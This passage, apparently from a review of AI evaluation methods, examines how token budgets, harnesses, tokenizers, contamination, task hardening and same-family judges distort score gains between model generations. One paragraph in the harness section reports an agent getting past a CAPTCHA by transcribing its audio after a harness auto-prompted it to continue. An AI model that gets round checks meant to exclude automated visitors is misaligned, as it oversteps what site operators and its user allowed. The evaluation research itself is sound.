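Two models can score about the same with 1 million tokens per task but very differently with 10 million. Capability curves plot score against token budget, so comparing two models' curves shows the distance between them at each budget. To draw the curves, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI gave each agent a very large budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first submitted its best answer. On a pass-or-fail test, the height of the curve at 2 million tokens is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then. One long run therefore gives a result for every budget below its cap. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

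The early part of a long run may not show how an agent would perform on a smaller token budget. An agent that knows it has only 2 million tokens may plan its work differently from one that has used the first 2 million of 10 million. METR (2026) therefore treats the two cases as comparable only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how many tokens it expects to have left.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

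Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would need. Token use followed a power law in human time with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A token cap therefore cuts off long tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. One test simulated an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

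The curve can rise because agents do better work when they think harder, or because larger tasks take more work, for people as well as agents. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two effects.

If the token cap is small enough, a test barely measures the model's ability. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gave agents a budget of 115,000 output tokens to build simulation models. Flash-Next passed 1 of 48 runs, and 26 of its 48 files were identical to the blank template because it had used up its budget before writing anything. The cap may not be the only cause of the low score, since the model may also have handled the simulation tools badly.

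### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues divide progress between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. Reliability is the share of attempts on those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve one of those tasks.

Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a benchmark and succeeds on 80% of its attempts at those tasks. With a large token budget, it scores about 40%. If its successor can solve 60% of the tasks and succeeds on 90% of its attempts at them, the successor scores 54%. But if the successor can solve only the same tasks, just as reliably, with half the tokens, both models score 40% at a large budget, and the newer one leads only at small budgets. Efficiency gains are therefore easiest to see at a small budget, but such a budget can hide an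 increase in the number of tasks a model can solve.

### Seven benchmarks and six main models

The main experiment covered Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple harness, which summarized the older part of any conversation that grew too long. Agents could keep submitting new answers, and in half the runs the harness reported whether each answer was right. The earlier AISI results come from two hacking tests, one run on ten models and the other on five.

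| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual published budget | Cap in the study | Gain from usual budget to cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
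| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Hacking challenges | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | 1, in 32 steps | – | 100 million | – |

Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end, which is why the software gains look so small here. In its own summary, however, AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. It reports about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, with Humanity's Last Exam run only up to 5 million tokens. AISI does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

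On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the questions may depend mainly on knowledge, that the grading model may not recognise further improvement, or that the harness may be poorly suited to the test. Letting a model resubmit still raised its best score, and the study credits the best answer in each run. But the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a doctor who received only the last answer would not get all of that benefit.

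### What the newer models gained

McFadyen and colleagues estimated how each part changed with release date. The table converts their estimates into the change from the oldest model to the newest, on tasks of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
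| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |

They conclude that newer models improve mainly in reach and reliability, and less consistently in efficiency. That fairly describes how widespread each gain is, since token use fell clearly on only four of the six benchmarks, but the 75% reduction in token use on hacking challenges is large. The estimates combine Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in order of release, so they describe overall progress more than progress within either family. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 tasks.

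More tokens widened the gap between generations on only some benchmarks. On the hacking challenges, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most later models kept improving. On the other three benchmarks, newer models gained barely more from each tenfold increase than older ones did.

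### A steeper trend at 50 million tokens

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates time horizons for its hacking challenges much like METR, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Among the best models of the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If a doubling took five months at the smaller budget, it would take just over three at the larger one. For the newest models, the larger budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

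This result may not carry over to science. In a hacking challenge, the agent searches for a hidden string of text, and finding it confirms success immediately. An agent that analyses patient samples gets no such confirmation, and a laboratory experiment can take days and return a noisy result. AISI itself expects the gains from compute to be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

McFadyen and colleagues tested agents with and without feedback on whether their answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, the difference between the two conditions was small enough that it could be due to chance, perhaps because an agent can check much of its own mathematics by running code.

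On scientific tasks, more thinking can help even without external feedback, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on genomic analysis, but it does not always widen the gap between generations. Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 was nearly as large at 20,000 tokens as at best effort, and on the heated plate task, longer thinking almost closed the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The 60% figure is best treated as a result about security tasks until someone measures the same trend on scientific ones.

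### Equal effort labels

To compare two generations fairly, an evaluator has to decide what to hold equal. The easiest choice is the effort label. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DecompGym*, ran 12 models at medium effort on 81 optimization problems, such as planning delivery routes or work shifts. An agent had to write a program that solved each problem by a prescribed method, and it could try up to ten times. These are the four pairs from adjacent generations of the same tier:

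| Models | Solved at first attempt | Agent time per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 → 5.5 | 57% → 95% | 121 → 22 seconds | 105,000 → 61,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 → 5.5 | 86% → 96% | 77 → 49 seconds | 138,000 → 76,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | 68% → 78% | 83 → 57 seconds | 278,000 → 200,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% → 100% | 94 → 115 seconds | 139,000 → 92,000 |

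In all four pairs, the newer model solved more problems on the first attempt and used fewer tokens. It also finished sooner in three pairs, but GPT-6.1 Sol took about 22% longer than GPT-6 Sol, so a tight time limit might favour the older model. The times and token counts include retries.

The ranking of the two Luna models also changed with the number of attempts. GPT-6 Luna solved eight more problems than GPT-5.6 Luna on the first attempt. When each model could diagnose its failures before trying again, GPT-5.6 Luna solved all 81 problems within three attempts and GPT-6 Luna solved 75. Cheng and colleagues ran each model through this procedure only once, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

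The same label can cover very different amounts of work, as Willison's drawings and the heated plate showed, and the problem is worse when the label is left unset. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request that doesn't specify a thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 and with thinking on Opus 5. Tools built on a model also have their own defaults. When Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* announced that users who had never chosen an effort level would move to xhigh automatically.

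### Equal tokens

A cap on tokens avoids the problem with labels, but the amount of text per token varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5 has a new tokenizer that produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's for the same text, as Willison noted at its release. Under the same cap, Sonnet 5 can therefore read and write only about 77% as much text. The ratio also varies with the material. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that the developer Abhishek Ray measured 47% more tokens for technical documentation with Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6, above the 35% that Anthropic gives as the upper end.

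A model's tokenizer can make its output seem longer than it is. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that, at max effort, Sonnet 5 scored 6 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on the company's combined index and used about 40% more output tokens per task. If Sonnet 5's tokenizer produces 30% more tokens for the same text, the model wrote only about 8% more text.

Evaluators also count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues count every input and output token equally. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and an input token that the provider has stored from an earlier turn counts a tenth as much. The difference is large for agents because the harness keeps resending the conversation. In the power electronics study, 99% of tokens over a month were input, and about 95% of that input was already stored. With that mix, a weighted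 budget of 5 million, where a new input token counts as one, would allow about 30 million unweighted tokens.

### Equal money and equal time

Giving each model the same dollar budget suits a laboratory that has to pay for the work, but the result depends on token prices. Anthropic cut the price of Opus from $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1 to $25 for Opus 4.5, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and charges $20 for Opus 5.5. Ten dollars therefore buys about 133,000 output tokens from Opus 4.1, 400,000 from Opus 4.5 and 500,000 from Opus 5.5. If generations were compared this way, part of the newer model's gain would come from its lower price.

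The cost of a task can change even when the price per token stays the same. Sonnet 5 launched at the same standard price as Sonnet 4.6, but it cost about twice as much per task in Artificial Analysis' test, at $2.29. On two tests of office work it took about three times as many turns, and each turn adds to the input. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have to run Sonnet 5 on about half as many tasks or at lower effort, and it couldn't infer from the 6-point lead at max effort how the two models would compare under that budget.

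Price changes can also reverse which model is cheaper per task within weeks. At the standard price, Sonnet 5 cost about 15% more per task than Opus 4.8. Anthropic initially sold Sonnet 5 for a third less, which would have made it about 23% cheaper per task than Opus 4.8 if the discount applied to every kind of token.

Comparing models at equal time matters when a scientist is waiting for a result or when a benchmark sets a time limit, as TerminalBench does. But speed depends partly on how the vendor serves the model. Anthropic offers a fast mode that runs Opus 4.8 at 2.5 times its normal speed, so it could do 2.5 times as much thinking before the same deadline. A model that finishes sooner can also use more tokens. In Cheng and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Luna took 57 seconds per problem and GPT-6 Astra took 87, but Luna used more than twice as many tokens.

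Whether to compare generations at equal tokens, cost or time should depend on the question. A comparison at equal tokens, adjusted for the tokenizer, comes closest to showing whether the model itself has improved. A comparison at equal cost or time shows whether a laboratory should switch to the newer model. Evaluators who record all three for every run let readers make more than one of these comparisons.

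### Can more tokens make up for less training?

If an older model could match its successor by using more tokens, part of the distance between them would be due to the token budget. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that reducing training compute by a factor of ten requires increasing inference compute, which is used to run the model, by about 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25.

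The estimate of 1.4 orders of magnitude is based on a single score, 70% on the hardest version of GPQA. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best at each level of token use. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. These published figures give a ratio of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, rather than 1.4. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders.

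The calculation also treats tokens as a measure of compute, but a model trained with less compute is often smaller and needs fewer operations per token. In that case, the calculation would overstate the inference compute required. Because the groups contain models from different vendors and dates, better training methods could also account for some of the difference.

The exchange works only up to a point, after which more tokens stop helping, and a less trained model may never reach the score. The rate also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but on another agent test the smaller model gained more. An evaluator can't use the estimate to convert a gap on the Claude or GPT ladder into training compute, because the estimate comes from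 short exam questions and the conversion would require knowing how much compute went into each model.

### Whole curves or one affordable budget

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched token budgets over a wide range and publishing the curve. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the token cap. Of the 61 published sources the study surveyed, 42 gave no token budget.

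The main argument for a single budget is that it saves tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so every further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the last. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe an evaluation with 107 tasks, five runs of each and up to 50 million tokens per run, which allows almost 27 billion tokens for one model. They found that they could distinguish successive generations with 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each, which use at most 20 million tokens in total, less than a thousandth as many. But the smaller test did not reliably predict which new tasks a model would solve with a larger budget, and those tasks account for much of the progress.

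A single token budget is enough when the curves are flat, as on HealthBench. It can be preferable when a larger budget would let the best models solve almost everything. According to METR, AISI found that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

Evaluators can check whether their budget is large enough by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if it is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means less than about 0.3 points for the last doubling. Every model on a ladder needs this check, because an older model's score may have levelled off at a budget where its successor's is still improving. Tests such as GeneBench-Pro, where the agent submits only once, need separate runs at each budget, so a curve takes more runs there than on AISI's tasks. A reasonable compromise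 would be to run the two newest models at a few budgets, on a sample of tasks that includes the longest ones.

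## How much of a gain comes from the harness?

The harness's contribution depends on which models and harnesses an evaluator compares, and it can be large enough to change whether an older or newer model scores higher. On a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1 in one harness and 36 points higher in another.

### How a harness changes a result

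A small difference between two harnesses can turn a success into a failure. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of the same model on the same task in different harnesses, using five models, four harnesses and three sets of computer tasks. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In both pi and openJiuwen, it started the image editor GIMP without a command to quit, so the program waited indefinitely for input. Pi sets no time limit on commands, and Kimi set none either, so the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline and failed. OpenJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout. Kimi then identified the missing command, checked the image and passed.

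The lack of a time limit on commands in pi matters less for a model that sets its own. GPT-6 Astra set one on more than half of its commands in pi, where it also earned its best scores on two of the three task sets.

A harness's tools and its rules for ending a run also matter. In the OpenHands harness, Kimi often sent an edit command without the text to insert. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs this way. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. When a model's turn hits the output limit, the pi harness ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

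In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a harness whose features they could switch off one at a time. Without summaries of older text, Qwen3.6-35B ran out of context space in 67 of 72 runs on long browser tasks, and its success rate fell from 44% to 5%. In another test, the model had to use a search function to find its tools. It found the right tool but then called it incorrectly in 95 of 96 runs, and its score stayed the same while its token use tripled.

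A harness's rule for ending a run can also affect whether a higher score means a better agent. On one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to solve it. Two harnesses ended the run there, and it failed. openJiuwen automatically sent a message telling the model to continue, so the model got past the CAPTCHA by transcribing its audio version and passed the task. That run scored higher, but many users would prefer the agent that stopped.

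Harnesses often differ mainly in whether the agent delivers an answer. Wang and colleagues compared five models on clinical calculations and on questions about long patient histories. In eight of these ten comparisons, scores on the questions answered in every harness differed by only 2 to 6 points. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. Evaluators should therefore report missing answers separately from wrong ones.

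Harnesses also differ in cost. On hard command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 60% with the pi harness at $4.66 per task and 52% with DeepSeek's harness at $19.94. A tight token budget would probably widen the gap in scores.

### Why the variance shares disagree

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) provides the strongest case that the harness hardly matters. The study tested three models in two harnesses on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra or operating an atomic force microscope. It includes more than 25,000 runs and attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the model and 1.5% to the harness.

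The 41.4% is the share attributed to a model's estimated reasoning ability, not simply the effect of swapping one model for another. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated this ability from each model's answers to separate reasoning questions in each domain, then used the estimate to help predict success on the tasks. Another 30.1% is attributed to the domain and how broadly the problem is posed.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. The versions of GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 are 13 months apart, and their abilities differ greatly. The two harnesses were nearly the same, with identical tools and step limits. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, while in the other harness it makes tool calls in a structured format.

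The harness's share of the variance in scores depends on which models are tested, even when its gain is constant. Suppose switching harnesses adds 10 points to every model's score. If two models are 40 points apart, the model accounts for 94% of the variance and the harness for 6%. If they are 10 points apart, each accounts for half. If they are only 5 points apart, as neighbours on a ladder may be, the harness accounts for 80%.

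Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. On the patient-history questions, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. With only three of the five models, the ratio was 1.45, so changing the harness produced more variance than changing the model.

A study can also fail to separate the model's effect from the harness's. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one harness, so a high score could reflect either a good model or a good harness. The paper therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two harnesses and every harness has at least two models. The harness's share fell from 38% to 14%, but the interval is still wide, from 2% to 39%.

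*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three open models in three harnesses, reports that model and harness each explain a very small share of the variance. Differences between its 642 tasks explain 32%.

| Study | Models and harnesses | Model | Harness | Fit between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | 3 and 2 | 41.4% | 1.5% | not given |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 and 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% |
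| Bulut, all runs | 111 and 65 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut, overlapping runs | 10 and 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 and 3 | 2.7% | 0.3% | not given |

The percentages can't be compared between studies, because some count differences between tasks as part of the total and others don't. In every row, however, the model's share is larger than the harness's, so a better harness is unlikely to make up for a much weaker model. Ríos-García and colleagues found more evidence for this by giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped on routine workflows, but on tasks such as identifying an unknown molecule, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

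None of this settles how much the harness matters on a ladder, where the models are usually close together.

### A ladder that changed direction

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a team at Princeton, tests many models in the same harnesses. In one of its tests, CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code from a published paper, installs the software the code needs, runs the code and answers questions about the results. The public test set has 45 papers, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

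The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* shows that Claude Opus 4.1 with a high reasoning setting scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent, a harness built for this test, and 33.3% in the general-purpose HAL Generalist Agent. With one run each, the difference of four papers (19 against 15) could easily be chance. The same model also solved four more papers in CORE-Agent at its default setting than at the high one, and more reasoning is unlikely to have made it that much worse.

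The differences between CORE-Agent and Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, are much larger. These are the scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard*, in order of release:

| Model | CORE-Agent, default | CORE-Agent, high | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 44.4% | 62.2% |
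| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.5 looked no better than its predecessor in CORE-Agent, but it solved 16 more papers in Claude Code, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's account, explains how this came to light in December 2025. The team had just published the 42% score when the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported a much better result using Claude Code. The team confirmed the result, then corrected the grading by accepting answers to eight tasks that the automatic grader had marked too strictly and removing one task that needed a dataset no longer online. The score rose to 95%, or 42 of 44 papers.

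The rise from 42% to 95% came from the harness (about 36 points) and the grading (about 18), with no change of model. The leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5, so the 95% doesn't belong on a capability ladder with the other models' scores.

The team offers two possible explanations for the harness effect. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. Both are consistent with Opus 4.1 doing better in CORE-Agent. Running Opus 4.5 in a simple harness from another developer, without the detailed instructions, could distinguish between them. A score near 78% would suggest that the instructions were the problem.

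Models other than Claude also show large harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 34 points lower in HAL Generalist Agent than in the software harness SWE-agent. Which harness works better can also depend on the model. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points higher in Codex.

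### When tools help strong models most

A harness could also favour newer models systematically, if stronger models make better use of what it offers. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this for proposing hypotheses. In the static setting, the model received a list of papers on a narrow subject and wrote a paragraph proposing a new hypothesis. In the active setting, it received only the subject's name and a literature search tool, which it could use up to ten times. Three language models graded the proposals from 1 to 10, with the most weight on originality.

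Across 28 models, most of them open, the correlation between a model's static score and its gain from the active setting was 0.69. The weakest quarter of models lost 0.18 points on average, while the strongest quarter gained 0.76. Measurement error doesn't explain the pattern, because a model whose static score was high by luck would appear to gain less from the tools, which would lower the correlation.

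Better reading material doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain. When Mo and colleagues gave each model the papers its own agent had found, but no search tool, scores barely rose above the static level. The active setting also requires valid tool calls over several turns, so weak models may have lost points by handling the tools badly. The gain came from clearer, more specific and more feasible proposals, which the graders did not find more original.

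The effect on a ladder is easy to see in three Gemini Flash models, which Mo and colleagues tested separately from the main group:

| Model | Static | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.10 | 5.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.59 | 6.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.87 | 6.22 |

From 2.5 to 3, scores rose by 0.49 points in the static setting and 1.24 in the active one. From 3 to 3.5, the static score kept rising but the active score did not. Across the main group, scores rose by 0.54 points in the static setting and 1.16 in the active one for each year later a model's knowledge cutoff was.

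A common harness therefore doesn't treat generations equally, even though every model receives the same tools. A score can be written as

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + fit between the two

When two models run in the same harness, subtracting one score from the other cancels the harness effect they share. The measured gain still combines the difference between the models with the difference in how well they fit this harness, because fit is specific to each pairing of model and harness.

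The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares several harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple one, on software repairs. The richer harnesses generally helped weaker models more, so a ladder measured with one of them would show smaller gains between generations. This is probably because these harnesses guide the model through steps that a strong model takes unprompted, while a search tool helps only a model that can search well. Mo and colleagues saw a hint of this when they made the agent test its idea with a thought experiment. A small Qwen model gained 0.61 points and the strongest DeepSeek model gained nothing, although the overall effect was not significant.

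### Three policies, three questions

An evaluator can run every model in one common harness, run each in its vendor's own harness, or look for the harness that suits each model best. The CORE-Bench scores make it possible to try all three on the same models. This table shows the gain in percentage points, using CORE-Agent at default settings as the common harness:

| Policy | Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 |
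|---|---|---|
| One common harness | +8.9 | −8.9 |
| The vendor's own harness | +15.6 | +35.6 |
| The best harness found for each model | +15.6 | +26.7 |

For the Opus models, the best-harness gain is smaller than the gain in Claude Code because Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent.

Testing models in a common harness shows what happens when a laboratory replaces only the model in its existing agent. K-Bench tested models this way. A laboratory that used CORE-Agent would have gained no accuracy by moving to Opus 4.5, though its bill for the 45 papers would have fallen from $412 to $169. This result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in other harnesses, so it is a poor measure of progress in the model itself.

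The vendor's harness is the right choice for measuring what a customer gains from the vendor's latest product. It can also serve as the common harness within one family if the evaluator keeps the same version for every model. If the version changes along with the model, the ladder measures the whole product. Zhang and colleagues' results include two short ladders of this kind. Scores rose by 8 to 12 points, depending on the field, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in Claude Code, and by 11 to 20 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. But GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, was also the grader. The grading was blind to which model had produced the work, but it may still have favored work that resembled GPT-5.6 Sol's own.

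A vendor's harness is not always the best one for its models. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the three task sets, but on hard command-line tasks it scored 8 points higher in OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex. The gain between generations can also depend on the harness. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual tasks, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 by 12.6 points in Claude Code and by 8.6 in Codex.

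Searching for the best harness for each model comes closest to showing what the model can do, but the search has to be equally thorough for every model, or those searched more thoroughly will look better. The search also tends to select harnesses that scored well by luck. If four harnesses are equally good and each score has a random error of about 3 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Wang and colleagues found a clear winner among five harnesses in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and test. An evaluator should therefore choose the harness on one set of tasks and report scores on another.

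The choice of harness policy also affects comparisons between vendors. On Li and colleagues' 63 command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5 by 30 points when both ran in pi and trailed by 8 when both ran in OpenHands. It led by 6 points when each model ran in its vendor's harness, and by 3 points, a difference of only two tasks, when each ran in its best harness.

After the Opus 4.5 result, the Princeton team considered looking for harnesses that suit particular models. It has since stopped adding models to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability, so its CORE-Bench ladder doesn't include the Claude models of 2026.

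## What else changes between one model's test and the next?

Even with the same harness and settings, the gap between two models' scores can depend on what each was trained on, who wrote the tasks, who graded the answers and which requests a model's safeguards blocked. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a set of scientific tasks written by Claude Opus 4.8, but 6 points lower on a set written by Sol itself.

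### Contamination

A later model's training data may include a benchmark's tasks or the papers they are based on. This contamination makes the gain on a ladder look too large. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the risk of contamination highest for tests of reproducing or rediscovering research, because their answers come from published papers that are very likely in the training data. An agent with web access can also find the answer during the test.

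*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two models from one family on 63 coding tasks. On 9 of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning contained likely examples of grading rules that its instructions never mentioned. Kimi K3's reasoning contained them on 1 task. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p is about 0.02), but the counts don't show how many extra tasks the newer model passed because it knew the rules.

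Evaluators can also look for contamination by changing the tasks slightly. MaxxBench altered the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and two models scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on the altered versions. The altered tasks may be harder, so a drop alone is weak evidence of contamination. On a ladder, it is more useful to check whether the newer model's score drops by more than the older one's.

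The evidence from research tasks is more reassuring, though weak. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, compares scores on tasks from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-5 scored 38.6 on the earlier medium-difficulty tasks and 31.7 on the later ones, but it did slightly better on the later hard tasks than on the earlier ones. With only 40 tasks split into six groups, the comparison could easily miss a 10-point advantage on the earlier tasks.

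Models are least likely to have seen a task's source material in training if it was published after every model's knowledge cutoff. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among its eight models, and excludes 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is no substitute, because models still use that knowledge. The next model may have trained on the benchmark's papers, so even these tasks need checking against each new model's cutoff.

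An evaluator can check older tasks for contamination by sorting them by publication date. Only the newer model's training data can include papers published between the two models' training cutoffs. If the newer model improves more on tasks from those papers than on tasks published after both cutoffs, and the two groups are otherwise equally difficult, contamination is the likely cause of the extra gain.

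### Tasks hardened against one model

Evaluators often make tasks harder until a current model fails them. This can make that model look weaker than it is and exaggerate its successor's gain. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automates this process for computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. A model writes a task and tries to solve it several times. If it succeeds too easily, it revises the task and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

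In one biology task, the agent had to count the original molecules in a sample using short sequence tags attached to them. In the first version, it only had to count the distinct tags. The revised version added sequencing errors, which create false tags, and the model counted the false tags as real in all three attempts.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote 150 tasks this way. The table shows average scores across the three fields, with the gain over the previous model in brackets:

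| Model | Tasks written by Opus 4.8 | Tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.9% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% (+1.4) | 82.3% (+16.9) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% (+19.5) | 88.9% (+6.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% (+7.9) | 78.9% (−5.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8% (+3.3) | 94.0% (+15.1) |

On its own tasks, each model that wrote tasks scored little or no higher than its predecessor, while its successor scored much higher. Kim and colleagues interpret the successors' gains of 19.5 and 15.1 points as a sign of how quickly new models overtake a fixed benchmark. But the same successors gained only 6.6 and 3.3 points on the other writer's tasks, so much of each gain probably comes from how the tasks were selected. Taken alone, Sol's 5.8-point drop on 150 tasks could be chance, but both families show the same pattern.

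The gap between tiers also changes with the model that wrote the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, the lower-tier model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 8 points on tasks Opus 4.8 wrote, but the two scored about the same on tasks Sol wrote.

The gain from the oldest model to the newest hardly depends on the writer. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 it was 20.9 points on one set and 23.5 on the other, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra it was 11.2 and 9.3. The bias mainly affects the middle model's score. If an evaluator can't avoid hardening tasks against a model on the ladder, comparing the models before and after it is more reliable than comparing either one with it. A better solution is to harden the tasks against models from several vendors. OpenAI used GPT models to make GeneBench-Pro's problems harder, which could have distorted the GPT ladder in the same way.

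### Judges from the same family

A language model that grades answers may favour those from models in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open models, mostly from 2024. Each judge chose between answers from two families, and no judge graded its own answers. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the scores that different judges gave the same answers. Judges from the Yi family gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available points, while judges from the other families gave them 42.1%. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

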